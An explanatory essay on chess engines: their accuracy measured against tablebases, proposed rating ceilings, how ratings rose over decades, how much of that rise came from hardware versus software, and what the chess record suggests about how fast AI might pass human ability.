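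A long win can still be understandable. Winning with two knights against a pawn can take 115 moves, yet the Russian composer Alexei Troitsky analysed that ending deeply by hand, and the tables later confirmed much of his work. The shortest win isn't always the easiest to understand, so endgame writers often recommend a slower method with a clear plan. Tables list the quickest move without an explanation, which may account for some of what looked alien to Krabbé.

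Nobody seems to have found usable rules for the 262-move win, though some may exist. Players have little reason to look for them, since the ending is rare and the fifty-move rule would usually make the longest wins worthless.

### How close are engines to perfect?

Tables make it possible to count an engine's mistakes exactly. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece positions in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. These are the results for a strong version of the network, first choosing moves without any search and then with a search of 400 steps:

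| Ending | Positions tested | Mistakes without search | Mistakes with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 |
| queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 |
| rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 |
| pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 |

With a search of 400 steps, Leela made no mistakes in three-piece endings and erred in about one in 29,000 positions across the four-piece endings. That is a very short search, which AlphaZero could complete in about a hundredth of a second. Longer searches removed most of the remaining errors, though in one position Leela kept choosing a king move that gave up the win until it had searched about 12,000 steps.

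In an ending with too many pieces for its tables, an engine can find the winning move and still underrate the position. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* describes an eight-piece position in which Black has only one winning move. A strong engine with access to six-piece tables found it within a minute on a modern laptop, but rated Black as only slightly better.

Nobody can measure mistakes this way in the opening or middlegame, where there are too many pieces for a table. Haque and colleagues note that when the best engines play themselves, the results vary from game to game. This is a sign that they still make mistakes, because perfect play from the same position would always give the same result. Giving a modern engine tablebases adds very little to its strength, so most of its remaining mistakes probably come earlier in the game.

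### Has chess been solved?

Chess has not been solved. Nearly everyone who studies the question believes the starting position is a draw, but nobody has proved it. The seven-piece tables hold about 4 × 10^14 positions, while Shannon estimated that the whole game has roughly 10^43.

A proof would not have to cover every position. To show that Black can always draw, for example, it would need only one good reply to each white move. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers is a draw, without working out the best move in every position. Chess is vastly larger, and theory offers little hope of a shortcut. Regan describes results showing that, when chess is extended to boards of any size and played without a fifty-move rule, the time needed to decide who wins grows exponentially with the size of the board. Those results don't strictly apply to a single 8×8 board, but they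 suggest that solving ordinary chess is hard too.

### Is there a highest possible rating?

If a strong engine can hold some draws even against a perfect opponent, that opponent's rating has an upper limit. Regan's argument starts with an engine rated R that draws at least a share d of its games against any opponent. Even if it loses all the others, it scores d/2. By the Elo formula, no opponent can then be rated more than

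x = 400 × log₁₀((2 − d)/d)

points above it on the basis of their games. For an engine that draws one game in five, (2 − 0.2)/0.2 is 9, the logarithm of 9 is about 0.954, and x is about 382.

| Share of games drawn | Engine's score | Opponent's greatest lead | Limit if the engine is rated 3600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 70 | 3670 |
| 50% | 25% | 191 | 3791 |
| 20% | 10% | 382 | 3982 |
| 10% | 5% | 512 | 4112 |

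The engine must not be too predictable. If it always played the same moves, an opponent who found one winning line could repeat it in every game, and d would fall to zero. Regan suggests that the engine may need to choose slightly inferior moves at random to prevent this.

The weak point is that nobody knows d, because there is no perfect player to test engines against. Stockfish and Reckless drew 69% of their 3,000 games, but a perfect player would presumably allow fewer draws. Perfect play also would not guarantee the highest rating. A table treats all drawing moves as equal, so a perfect player who chose among them at random might draw with weak opponents whom a slightly less accurate player would beat by setting them difficult problems.

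Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that no player or program will ever pass about 4000, because a strong enough player can always force a draw. Much of the article is a conversation with ChatGPT, and neither Friedel nor ChatGPT calculates the figure. In Regan's terms, a limit of 4000 amounts to assuming that an engine rated 3600 would draw about 18% of its games against the best possible opponent. One reader, jbuczyna, commented that around 2010 he had estimated a limit of about 3800 by extrapolating the rise in draws between engines, and that he now thought 3700 might be closer, but he did not show the calculation.

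Friedel's reasoning supports a limit, but not any particular number, because each engine rating list has its own baseline. Six months before the article appeared, CCRL already listed Stockfish 18 at 4103 for Chess960.

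## Forty years of rating gains and the share owed to hardware

The ratings of the best chess machines rose by about 2,000 points from Bernstein's 1957 program to the engines that overtook the best humans in 2006. People who have measured how fast the ratings rose get similar answers, but they disagree about how much of the gain came from faster computers.

### How many points a year

Around 1994, L. Stephen Coles fitted a straight line to machine ratings in *Computer Chess*, an article in Dr. Dobb's, and found a gain of 800 points in 20 years, or 40 a year. The best human ratings were rising by about two points a year, so Coles calculated that the two lines would cross in 1997, at about 2820. In May 1997 Kasparov, rated about 2815, lost to Deep Blue.

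Coles thought the trend line might prove wrong in either direction. Progress might slow, because an extra ply seemed to add 250 rating points to a weak program but only about 100 to one above master level. But Coles also thought IBM's planned machine might beat the champion as early as 1994.

Moravec's *ROBOT* (1998) reports ratings rising from 800 in 1956 to just over 2700 in 1997, about 46 points a year. Grace found a gain of 50 points a year on the Swedish list between 1985 and 2007. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) has the longest series, covering programs from 1957 to 2019, and reports a gain of 37.6 points a year.

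The last column of the table shows how long it would take at each rate to gain the 2,051 points between a beginner's rating of 800 and Kasparov's peak of 2851.

| Source | Period | Points a year | Years to cross the human range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | 1957–2019 | 37.6 | 55 |
| Dr. Dobb's | 1950 to about 1993 | 40 | 51 |
| Moravec | 1956–1997 | 46 | 44 |
| Grace | 1985–2007 | 50 | 41 |

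The Swedish figure is probably the highest because the list began with cheap home machines, which were much weaker than the custom hardware of the time and so had more room to improve. Games between similar programs also tend to exaggerate differences in strength.

AI Impacts put the actual crossing time at 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, or 42 points a year. This rate restates how long the crossing took without explaining it, but it does show that no single stage held the machines up for most of that time. At 40 points a year, a program needs 25 years to get from average tournament player (1500) to grandmaster (2500). Machines took about 23, from Mac Hack in 1967 to Deep Thought in 1990. The remaining 350 points to Kasparov's peak should take another nine years, and they took seven if one counts to Deep Blue or sixteen if one counts to Rybka. Uncertainty about the starting rating makes little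 difference. At a steady 42 points a year, the climb would take about five years longer if Bernstein's program was rated 600, and about five years less if it was rated 1000.

### Smooth on one list, uneven on another

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018 for sudden jumps equal to at least ten years of ordinary progress. It found none that large, and the largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years.

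In 2008 the Swedish association moved its rating list from a 1200 MHz processor to a four-core 2.4 GHz processor running a 64-bit operating system, and Deep Rybka 3 took over the lead. Rybka had been rated 2902 in June 2006, and the new version entered at 3238 in September 2008, a gain of 336 points. Ordinary progress at 50 points a year accounts for about 113 of them, and the remaining 223 equal a little over four more years of progress at that rate. The average program on the list gained 120 points from the new hardware, which leaves about 100 points, or two years of progress, attributable to Rybka 3 itself.

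Hippke, whose Stockfish experiments are described below, thought the jump appeared only on the Swedish list. But Grace had found jumps at about the same time on CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware, so part of the jump was probably real.

The Swedish list covers programs that anyone could buy, running on ordinary computers. The record looks much less regular if it follows the strongest machine of any kind:

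| From | To | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, about 800 (1957) | Mac Hack, 1493 (1967) | 69 |
| Mac Hack | early Chess 4, about 1600 (1973) | 18 |
| early Chess 4 | Chess 4.7, 2030 (1978) | 86 |
| Chess 4.7 | Deep Thought, 2552 (1990) | 44 |
| Deep Thought | Deep Blue, about 2850 (1997) | 43 |
| Deep Blue | Rybka, 2902 (2006) | 6 |

These rates are rough, because they mix American, international and Swedish ratings and some of the ratings could be off by 100 or 200 points. IBM's retirement of the strongest machine in the world explains the last row, since programs on ordinary processors spent the next nine years catching up with it. The fastest reliable stretch came in the mid-1970s, when the Northwestern team had a program that could use a faster computer and then got one. Progress looked smoother when many programmers were each improving a product a little every year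 than when it depended on one team and one machine.

### The case for hardware

Thompson and colleagues studied how much computing power contributes to progress in several fields, including chess, Go and weather forecasting. For chess programs, they used results against people up to 2006 and then results from the world computer championships, where programs play one another. They measured computing power in positions searched per second.

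For the 31 programs with both figures, the best-fitting line was

rating = 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

so a program that searches ten times as many positions should be 242 points stronger. The standard error on the 242 is 16. Differences in speed accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and the paper leaves the other 12% to everything else, including better algorithms.

Chess programs became 38% faster each year. At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in speed, that should add about 34 points a year (242 × 0.14, the base-10 logarithm of 1.38). Ratings rose by 37.6 points a year, so by this estimate faster searching produced nine tenths of the gain.

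Other estimates of the value of speed are similar. The Deep Blue team planned on 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed. In Moravec's account, ratings rose by 1,900 points while the number of lines a machine could explore grew ten-millionfold, which comes to 271 points per tenfold increase if the whole gain is attributed to speed. Moravec attributed most of it to speed, though he also mentioned "a handful of good ideas" and better scoring of positions.

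### Two lines that both go up

A regression of this kind can easily overstate hardware's effect by including gains that came from software. Suppose faster computers added 20 points a year and better programs added another 20. With speed growing by 38% a year, a tenfold increase takes about 7.15 years, and ratings rise by 286 points in that time. The regression would give 286 points per tenfold increase in speed, twice the true effect.

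In the paper's data, the year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in chess programs' speed. If ratings and speed were unrelated except that both rose over time, the regression would still attribute about 88% of the yearly rating gain to speed. That is 33 points, close to the 34 it did attribute. Ratings and speed are probably linked by more than the passage of time, since two unrelated trends should have fitted each other a little less well than these do. But the 34-point estimate can't separate the effect of faster computers from that of better programs.

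Thompson and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave two answers. First, engineers have shown by experiment that more computing improves results, so the direction of cause and effect is not in doubt. Belle's games against itself had shown this for chess, but the dispute is about how much speed helps, not whether it does. Second, people spent heavily on fast machines, which they would be unlikely to do without some benefit. In chess this argument applies mostly to the years before 1997, because the cost of the computers peaked with Deep Blue and then fell while ratings kept rising.

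They also ran a stricter test of whether larger changes in speed from one program to the next went with larger changes in rating. For chess, a tenfold increase in speed went with a gain of only 93 points, with a standard error of 55, and speed explained 3% of the variation. They describe the results as statistically significant in every field, but the chess result falls short of the usual 5% level. The test is also very noisy, with a typical error of 1,767 points, more than the distance from a beginner to a grandmaster, so it is also weak evidence against a large role for hardware.

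Individual machines give a clearer picture, so the table compares the rating each one earned or is usually given with the rating the line predicts from its speed.

| Machine | Positions a second | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program, 1957 | 6 | 1270 | about 800 |
| Chess 4.7, 1978 | 3,000 | 1920 | 2030 |
| Deep Thought, 1990 | 750,000 | 2500 | 2552 |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | 200 million | 3090 | about 2875 |
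| Deep Fritz 10, 2006 | 8 to 9 million | 2750 | about 2870 |
| Pocket Fritz 4, 2009 | under 20,000 | 2120 | 2898 |

The line predicts ratings well from 1978 to 1990. It overrates Bernstein's 1957 program by nearly 500 points and underrates Pocket Fritz, from 2009, by nearly 800, as one would expect if programs improved greatly between those dates and the line doesn't account for that improvement. Phones are good evidence for this because they broke the link between a machine's date and its speed.

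In their conclusion, Thompson and colleagues credit computing power together with "the algorithm changes needed to harness it". If the 88% covers both, it is easier to accept, but it doesn't measure the share owed to hardware alone.

### Different programs on the same computer

Grace measured software progress more directly by holding the hardware fixed, using CCRL's ratings. Rybka 4.1 was rated 204 points above Rybka 1.1, the best engine of 2006. By 2013 the leading engine, Komodo, was 256 points ahead of Rybka 1.1 on the same number of processors, a gain of about 37 points a year from software alone. Grace didn't want to project this rate backwards, because nearly all the gain had come from a single jump in 2008.

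When the Swedish association changed computers in 2008, the average program gained 120 points. The new computers had twice the processor speed, four times as many cores and 64-bit processing. Grace estimated from CCRL data that doubling the number of cores adds 30 to 60 points and that moving to 64 bits adds about 30. That leaves roughly zero to 30 points for doubling the processor speed.

This last figure must be too low. Two cores can't search better than one core running twice as fast, since some of their work overlaps. *Useful data*, a page on the Stockfish team's wiki, reports tests in which the engine gained 179 points from running on eight cores instead of one, and 218 from having eight times as long on one core. So doubling the speed should add at least as much as doubling the cores. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the cores.

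Hardware's share of the gains depends heavily on how many points each doubling of speed adds. If speed doubles every two years, hardware supplies 30 of the 50 points gained each year on the Swedish list when a doubling adds 60 points, but 15 when it adds 30. Grace concluded that hardware was responsible for about half of all progress and described the estimates as very noisy. That seems a fair summary of what was known in 2013.

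### One program on slower and slower computers

Hippke measured the value of speed directly by slowing down Stockfish 8. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* starts from the engine's CCRL rating of 3302 on an older processor at 22.5 seconds a move, enough time to search 17.5 million positions. Hippke then had the engine play a copy of itself with half as much time, had that copy play another with half that copy's time, and so on through twelve halvings.

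The first halving lowered the rating by 14 points and the last by 335. The losses in between are scattered, so the table groups the halvings in fours. The last column converts each loss to the points gained from a tenfold increase, for comparison with the 242 that Thompson and colleagues found.

| Positions per move | Points lost | Average per halving | Equivalent per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million down to 1.1 million | 97 | 24 | 81 |
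| 1.1 million down to 68,000 | 403 | 101 | 335 |
| 68,000 down to 4,300 | 899 | 225 | 747 |

The rating gain from faster hardware depends heavily on how fast the computer already is. The figure of 242 falls between the first two rows, but no single figure applies across the whole range. A doubling of speed in the 1980s, when programs searched far fewer positions, probably added several times as many points as a doubling does now.

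The overall pattern in the table is more reliable than the exact numbers. The results in the upper part come from matches of only 100 games, so each is uncertain by about 40 points either way, even if two thirds of the games were drawn. Ed Schröder ran similar matches with Stockfish 9, reported in rebel13.nl's *Experiments*. Doubling its time added 109 points in very fast games (40 moves in 15 seconds), 46 when each side had five minutes for 40 moves, and 45 when each had 20 minutes. Schröder also found diminishing returns, but the gain levelled off at about 45 points instead of continuing to shrink towards 14.

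The gain from each doubling also varies by engine. In an experiment that Hippke cited, Houdini 3 still gained 70 points per doubling at up to four million positions a move, while Stockfish 8 was already gaining less than that at about one million. Part of the flattening may therefore come from how programmers tuned a particular engine rather than from chess itself.

### How large was the overhang?

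Such experiments also give an estimate of the hardware overhang in chess, the unused potential of existing computers. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) estimated that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 100 MHz 486, a home computer processor from 1994. Programs of the day did not reach that level on home computers until about 2005 or 2006. Hippke put the overhang at slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

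That first version estimated Stockfish's speed on old processors from the number of instructions they could carry out per second. The second version used measured speeds instead and moved the date from 1994 to 1997, which shortened the overhang to about ten years at most. But its own figures suggest an earlier date. A 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 ran Stockfish 8 at 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, and the engine was rated about 2980 with that many positions. It would be stronger still at the tournament pace of three minutes a move. The 1994 estimate therefore looks more accurate, and the overhang was probably more than ten years.

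Old computers also had very little memory, and modern engines benefit from a large transposition table. The effect is fairly small, however. *Useful data* reports that reducing the table from 64 MB to 1 MB lowered a recent Stockfish's rating by about 48 points in one-minute games. The loss was larger in longer games, because the engine had more positions to store, but a slow computer produces few positions. A more serious limitation is that the ratings come from a chain of matches between copies of one engine, not from rated games on the old machines. Since self-play exaggerates rating differences, the real losses at low speed were probably smaller, which would again make the overhang larger.

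The overhang narrows on very slow machines, where no program can look far ahead. It also depends on the type of program. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a large neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on a 1990s processor, and older machines may not be able to run such networks.

### Stockfish 3 against Stockfish 13

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran the opposite experiment, giving an old program more computing power until it caught up with a new one. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same eight years, a good home processor became only about eight times as fast at running Stockfish.

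Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing power gained it 189 points. Hardware's share of the progress depends on the total gap between the two versions. That gap was 631 points when the Stockfish team had its versions play one another, but 379 on CCRL, where both versions play many other engines. Self-play made the same improvement look two thirds larger. Hippke divided 189 by each figure and concluded that hardware explained 30% to 50% of progress and software the rest.

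This calculation overstates hardware's share. Both figures for the gap compare the two versions on equal hardware, so the whole gap is due to software, and the 189 points from hardware must be added to it. Total progress over the eight years was therefore about 568 points using the CCRL figure, or 820 using the self-play figure, and hardware's share was 33% or 23%. Counting in doublings of computing power gives a similar share, 38%, because software was worth five doublings and hardware supplied three. Hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, so the figures might be different in longer games.

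The gap between 631 and 379 is also a reason to be cautious about the gains reported with each new release. The Stockfish team's blog reported that version 16 was up to 50 points stronger than version 15, but that figure came from self-play. The choice of openings also affects the measured gain. *Useful data* includes a tournament among versions 7 to 15, played with five seconds a side plus a small increment, in which version 15 finished 555 points ahead of version 7 with one set of openings and 661 points ahead with another.

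### Why the share has several answers

Part of the difficulty is that hardware and software improve each other's results. Take an old and a new program and run each on an old and a new computer. These ratings are invented:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2400 | 2800 |
| New program | 3000 | 3500 |

The total gain is 1,100 points. If the computer improves first, hardware adds 400 points and software then adds 700. If the program improves first, software adds 600 and hardware then adds 500. Hardware's share is therefore 36% or 45%, depending only on the order, and neither order is correct. The 100-point difference comes from combining the two improvements, because the new program makes better use of the new computer.

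Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how large that combined part is. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. For example, a method that prunes most of the tree may be useless in a four-ply search but excellent in a 20-ply one, so it would not have helped much if a programmer had thought of it in 1975.

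Christiano offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment with two matches:

1. The old engine runs on its original hardware, and the experimenter reduces the new engine's computing power until the two are equal.
2. The new engine runs on its own hardware, and the experimenter increases the old engine's computing power until the two are equal.

If the new engine needs 1% of the old engine's computing power in the first match, software has improved by a factor of 100 at the job the old program was written for. If the old engine needs 10,000 times the new engine's computing power in the second match, the additional factor of 100 comes from adaptation to modern machines.

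Hippke ran the old program Rebel 6.0 against Stockfish 14 on a modern computer, and Rebel lost all 1,000 games. With 95% confidence, Rebel was at least about 1,130 rating points weaker, but the result doesn't show how much more computing power it would have needed to match Stockfish.

Later tests by the Stockfish team come close to what Christiano asked for, though only for versions three years apart. According to *Useful data*, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as much time as Stockfish 17 to match it in games of ten seconds a side. In games of a minute a side it needs about 16 times as much, a figure extrapolated from tests that went only up to eight times. Part of the newer version's advantage therefore comes from making better use of extra time. But a factor of six is about two and a half doublings and a factor of 16 is four, so well over half of the improvement already appears in the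 short games.

In the same tests, whether Stockfish 17's lead grew or shrank in longer games depends on the unit used to measure it. With ordinary balanced openings, the lead fell by a third, from 108 rating points in the short games to 72 in the longer ones, because more games were drawn. Its advantage measured in computing power nearly tripled.

Other results suggest some adaptation to fast machines. Schröder played ProDeo, an engine of an older type, against Stockfish 8, with both limited to the same search depth. ProDeo scored 92% at four plies, 44% at ten and 30% at twelve. Stockfish prunes so heavily that it reaches a given depth with much less work, so the match isn't a fair comparison of strength. But it shows that Stockfish's pruning is unreliable in shallow searches and helps in deep ones.

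Larry Kaufman, a developer of Komodo, found something similar at equal time. Kaufman (2020) wrote in *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* that Komodo was stronger than Stockfish 11 below about ten plies, so the best engine for a very old computer might not be the best one today. In quick tests reported in the same thread, the two engines were equal at about 15 thousandths of a second a move. Stockfish searches roughly 35,000 positions in that time on a modern processor. A 386 from 1989, at about 1,000 positions a second, would need 35 seconds, well within the three minutes a move of a tournament game. So Stockfish would probably have been the better engine even on a home computer from 1989, despite its adaptation to fast machines.

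Some software gains also depend on hardware used during development. Much of Stockfish's strength comes from Fishtest's volunteer computers and the huge training set behind its neural network. The finished engine may run on a modest machine, but nobody could have produced it in 1990. Christiano wanted to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned evaluation wherever making them took more computing than the old programmers had. Counting these components as software gains overstates what human ingenuity contributed.

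### A rough division

By a different estimate, faster search accounts for slightly more than half of the climb through the human range. Bernstein's program searched about six positions a second in 1957, and Deep Fritz searched about 8.5 million in 2006, or 1.4 million times as many. If each ply takes six times as much work as the one before, that speedup is enough for about eight extra plies, from four to twelve. The fifth ply would add about 200 points, which is what Belle gained per ply at low depths, and the sixth through twelfth would add 890, based on Fritz's gains in Heinz's experiment. The total is about 1,090 of the 2,070 points between the two programs.

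Both sets of figures come from self-play, so the true contribution of speed may have been smaller. Bernstein's program could not have gained as much strength from extra speed, so even the half credited to speed depended on programmers finding alpha-beta, good move ordering and transposition tables. Grace reached about the same division from later data, so "roughly half" is a reasonable estimate for the period up to 2006.

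Since then hardware's share has fallen. Stockfish gained about 45 points a year in its own tests on equal hardware between versions 16 and 19. Hardware adds only 9 to 17 points a year if processors still become eight times as fast every eight years and each doubling of speed adds between 24 points (Hippke's average at high speed) and 45 (Schröder's figure for slow games). That is between a sixth and just over a quarter of the combined gain from hardware and software.

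## What the chess record is taken to show about AI takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People will have time to notice and respond if takeoff lasts decades, but they may not if it lasts weeks. People who disagree about takeoff have long argued over chess, because it is one of very few tasks in which ratings recorded machines' progress across the whole human range.

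### The small-human-range argument

The argument for a quick crossing of the human range comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" at one end to Einstein at the other. On Yudkowsky's scale, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein are all near the left end, and the scale continues far to the right. The distance between the two humans, Yudkowsky wrote, "is tiny, in the space of brain designs". The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *Superintelligence* (2014).

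Yudkowsky (2006) had already given the biological reasoning in a draft chapter on AI risk, which put the whole human range in "a small dot on the range from amoeba to human". The inference runs roughly as follows:

1. A complex organ needs many genes that work together. If it needs ten, and half the population carries each one, only one person in 1,024 has the full set. Evolution therefore can't build such an organ unless nearly everyone carries the genes.
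2. All healthy people therefore have the same basic brain design and differ only in small adjustments.
3. The difference in design between a chimpanzee and any human is much larger.
4. The work of building an AI roughly tracks these differences in design.
5. An AI that has reached the level of a dull human therefore needs little further work to pass a brilliant one.

The conclusion about timing depends on the assumption that engineering work tracks brain design. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* treats this assumption as an extra claim that only some versions of the argument include.

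### The chess counterexample

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, answered with chess. Machines became superhuman through "about four decades of beating increasingly good players", beginning with beginners. AI Impacts likewise gives roughly forty years for the climb from 1300 to 2800, while its figure of 49 years starts from 800. The reasoning is:

1. Ratings put beginners, champions and machines on one scale.
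2. Machines needed decades to climb from beginner to champion in chess, and progress in Go, checkers and backgammon was also slow.
3. If little work separated a weak human from a strong one, the climb should have been short.
4. So a lot of work separates them in these tasks, although all the human players have the same kind of brain.
5. General ability combines many narrow skills. If each of them crosses the human range gradually, and at a different time, general ability probably won't cross it much faster.

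AI Impacts also explains how such similar brains can perform so differently. Every generation acquires harmful mutations, and breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, whether or not the machine was hard to design. Slow and fast runners also have nearly identical bodies. Two brains can therefore be close in design even if turning a weak AI into a strong one takes years of work. But AI Impacts accepts that some variation among people would exist however easy or hard intelligence is to improve, so the variation alone is a poor guide to the pace of AI.

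Scott Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing, and in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) he tried to reconcile it with Grace's data. One of his suggestions was that human brains are badly suited to chess. He compared them to a powerful gaming computer that can run only Minecraft, whose owner has to build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks. A beginner would then play close to the worst possible chess, which would explain why programs reached beginner level almost immediately but took decades to get through the rest of the range. Alexander's own objection was that self-driving cars also seemed stuck between bad and good human drivers, although driving uses skills that evolution did shape.

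### Does "slow" depend on the scale?

When a chess program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. At 42 points a year, those odds double in just under three years. A program climbing from 800 to Kasparov's peak at that rate would have about 12% of its final odds after 40 years and would gain half of them in the last three years. A graph of odds instead of ratings would show the same record as a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise.

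The same games also fit either of two descriptions of the human range: small differences in intelligence produce enormous differences in results, or the differences in intelligence are themselves enormous. Rating lists can't be used to tell which is true, so the claim that the human range is "tiny" is hard to test until someone specifies the unit.

Machines passed beginners in about 1957 and the champion in about 2006 on any scale that ranks players in the same order. A different scale changes the shape of the curve between those dates, so it affects the claim that progress was gradual but not the claim that it took about half a century.

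In a written discussion with Christiano and Cotra in September 2021, Yudkowsky wondered what the chess graph would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. In 1962 Kotok's program sometimes did well against quite good players who started without a queen, worth nine pawns by Shannon's count. In 1997 Deep Blue played Kasparov on even terms. According to the 2025 estimate from Jerusalem, Leela can give a grandmaster a knight, worth three pawns, in a slow game. By this crude measure, computers gained nine pawns in 35 years and three in the next 28. The opponents differed in strength, and a pawn matters more between strong players, but computers still took decades to go from needing a queen to giving a knight.

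### Faster computers and more researchers

Grace acknowledged that hardware progress may have determined how fast chess programs improved, and that it might not do so for general AI. Search speed doubled about 20 times between 1957 and 2006. If it had doubled every six months, the same increase would have taken ten years. But nearly half the gain in strength came from better software, which faster chips would not have produced.

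General AI might also gain more from each doubling. Grace made a very rough estimate from human brains:

1. The standard deviation of brain size is about 10%, so doubling a brain's size is a change of about seven standard deviations.
2. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about one third, so a doubling should raise intelligence by about two standard deviations.
3. A book on chess talent equates that to about 300 rating points, without justifying the figure.

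Grace estimated that chess programs gain 30 to 60 points per doubling. At that rate, climbing from 800 to 2851 takes 34 to 68 doublings, compared with about seven at the 300 points per doubling estimated for brains. The brain estimate extrapolates a correlation among ordinary people far beyond the range of real brains. In Hippke's experiments, very slow programs gained over 200 points per doubling, so the difference between brains and programs may be smaller than in Grace's figures.

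Thompson and colleagues found that each doubling of computing power added only a fixed amount to performance in weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration, as it had in chess. Economists usually assume a power law instead, under which doubling the input multiplies the output by a fixed factor.

The research effort in chess was also small. One person or a handful wrote most of the leading programs before 2006, while far more people work on general AI. Stockfish gives some idea of what a larger effort can do. With its volunteers' help, it gained about 80 Elo points a year between 2016 and 2021, compared with the usual 50. Self-play inflates the 80, but improvements had also become harder to find. The better organised effort sped up progress, but not enough to do decades of work in months.

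### Programs that did not design their successors

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) discusses this using k, which in a nuclear reactor is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible.

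One argument that k is below 1 comes from chess search, where computing power must grow exponentially to add plies at a steady rate. If an AI's returns were similarly logarithmic, equal to the natural logarithm of the work invested, a million units of work would yield about 13.8155 units. If the AI added those to the million and invested the total, it would again get 13.8155 units to four decimal places, so self-improvement would stop almost at once.

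But that calculation assumes the program stays the same, and Yudkowsky noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware. People wrote those algorithms, and Deep Blue could not help Hsu design a chip, so most of the chess record provides no direct evidence of what happens when AI systems do AI research.

AlphaZero comes closer to a fast takeoff, since it crossed the entire human range in a few hours of playing itself. Christiano agreed in the 2021 discussion that if AI improved AI the way AlphaZero improved, it would happen extremely fast. But DeepMind used enormous computing power and drew on decades of earlier research. AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish 8 amounted to only one or two years of ordinary progress, so the best chess available to anyone improved much less than AlphaZero did during training.

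Testing might slow an AI that did research, as it slows Stockfish's developers. An AI that thought of improvements a hundred times faster than people would still have to wait for tens of thousands of test games, unless it also found a better test.

Yudkowsky's paper also describes a middle position, with k only slightly above 1, and attributes it to the economist Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, the whole world economy contributes to AI research, and no single AI adds more than a small fraction. Growth speeds up gradually until the economy takes between a month and a year to double. Open-source chess fits the gradual part of this view, because its gains came from many people making small changes and reading one another's code, but it offers no evidence about growth on the scale Hanson predicted.

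AI Impacts concedes that self-improvement could make a future crossing of the human range much faster than past ones, but still thinks the size of that range relative to the range below it should be informative. That comparison is awkward for chess, because programs spent almost no time below beginner level.

### How much can one game show?

A reader of Grace's 2015 article pointed out that a chess champion has had far more training than a beginner, so the gap between them doesn't measure general intelligence alone. Similarly, a language model trained on general text and then on British history would answer history questions much better after the second stage. General models might need 20 years of progress to do as well without the special training, but that wouldn't mean that the range of intelligence is wide. Competitive games may also reward practice more than most tasks do.

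This is a serious problem for anyone who uses chess to measure the range of human intelligence. It matters less for predicting when AI will do expert work, since scientists and engineers also train for years and an AI has to match the skill that training gives them.

Chess may also be an unusually slow case. A commenter on *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* argued that a problem has a long record of progress only if nobody solves it quickly, so choosing chess for its consistent record is selection bias. A reader of Grace's 2013 report cited verifiable computation, which lets one computer check another's work without repeating it, as a field with much larger jumps. A presentation in that field described an improvement of 20 orders of magnitude in three years.

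Christiano accepted that chess isn't the most relevant domain for future AI. When a reader objected that neural networks were too different, he replied that learning how performance responds to research effort in several fields would still be some evidence about neural networks.

Alexander suggested another reason why machines can stay within the human range for a long time. They may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that their average falls in between. Chess programs, for example, were excellent at tactics long before they could handle closed positions. Alexander still found it surprising that the average so often fell within the human range.

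### What Christiano and Yudkowsky expected to see

In the 2021 discussion, Christiano asked Yudkowsky to predict the graph of engine strength over time. Yudkowsky had no strong opinion but guessed that the slope "jumps a bit for Deep Blue, then levels off" and jumps again for AlphaZero and related systems. Christiano replied by citing the Swedish rating list.

On that list, the rate of improvement did not visibly change when programs passed the human champion. Ratings rose by about 50 points a year up to 2007. By AI Impacts' figures, the top rating rose from 2902 in 2006 to 3558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year. Deep Blue never appeared on the list. Yudkowsky's guess fits the record better for the strongest machine of any kind, but only because IBM retired Deep Blue. Neural networks did produce a jump, but the gain from Stockfish's first network equaled only two to three years of ordinary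 progress.

There was little reason to expect the rate of improvement to change when engines passed the best human players. Engines didn't depend on copying those players, so passing them didn't remove a source of improvement. Progress might have sped up if the stronger engines had taken over the programmers' work, but they didn't.
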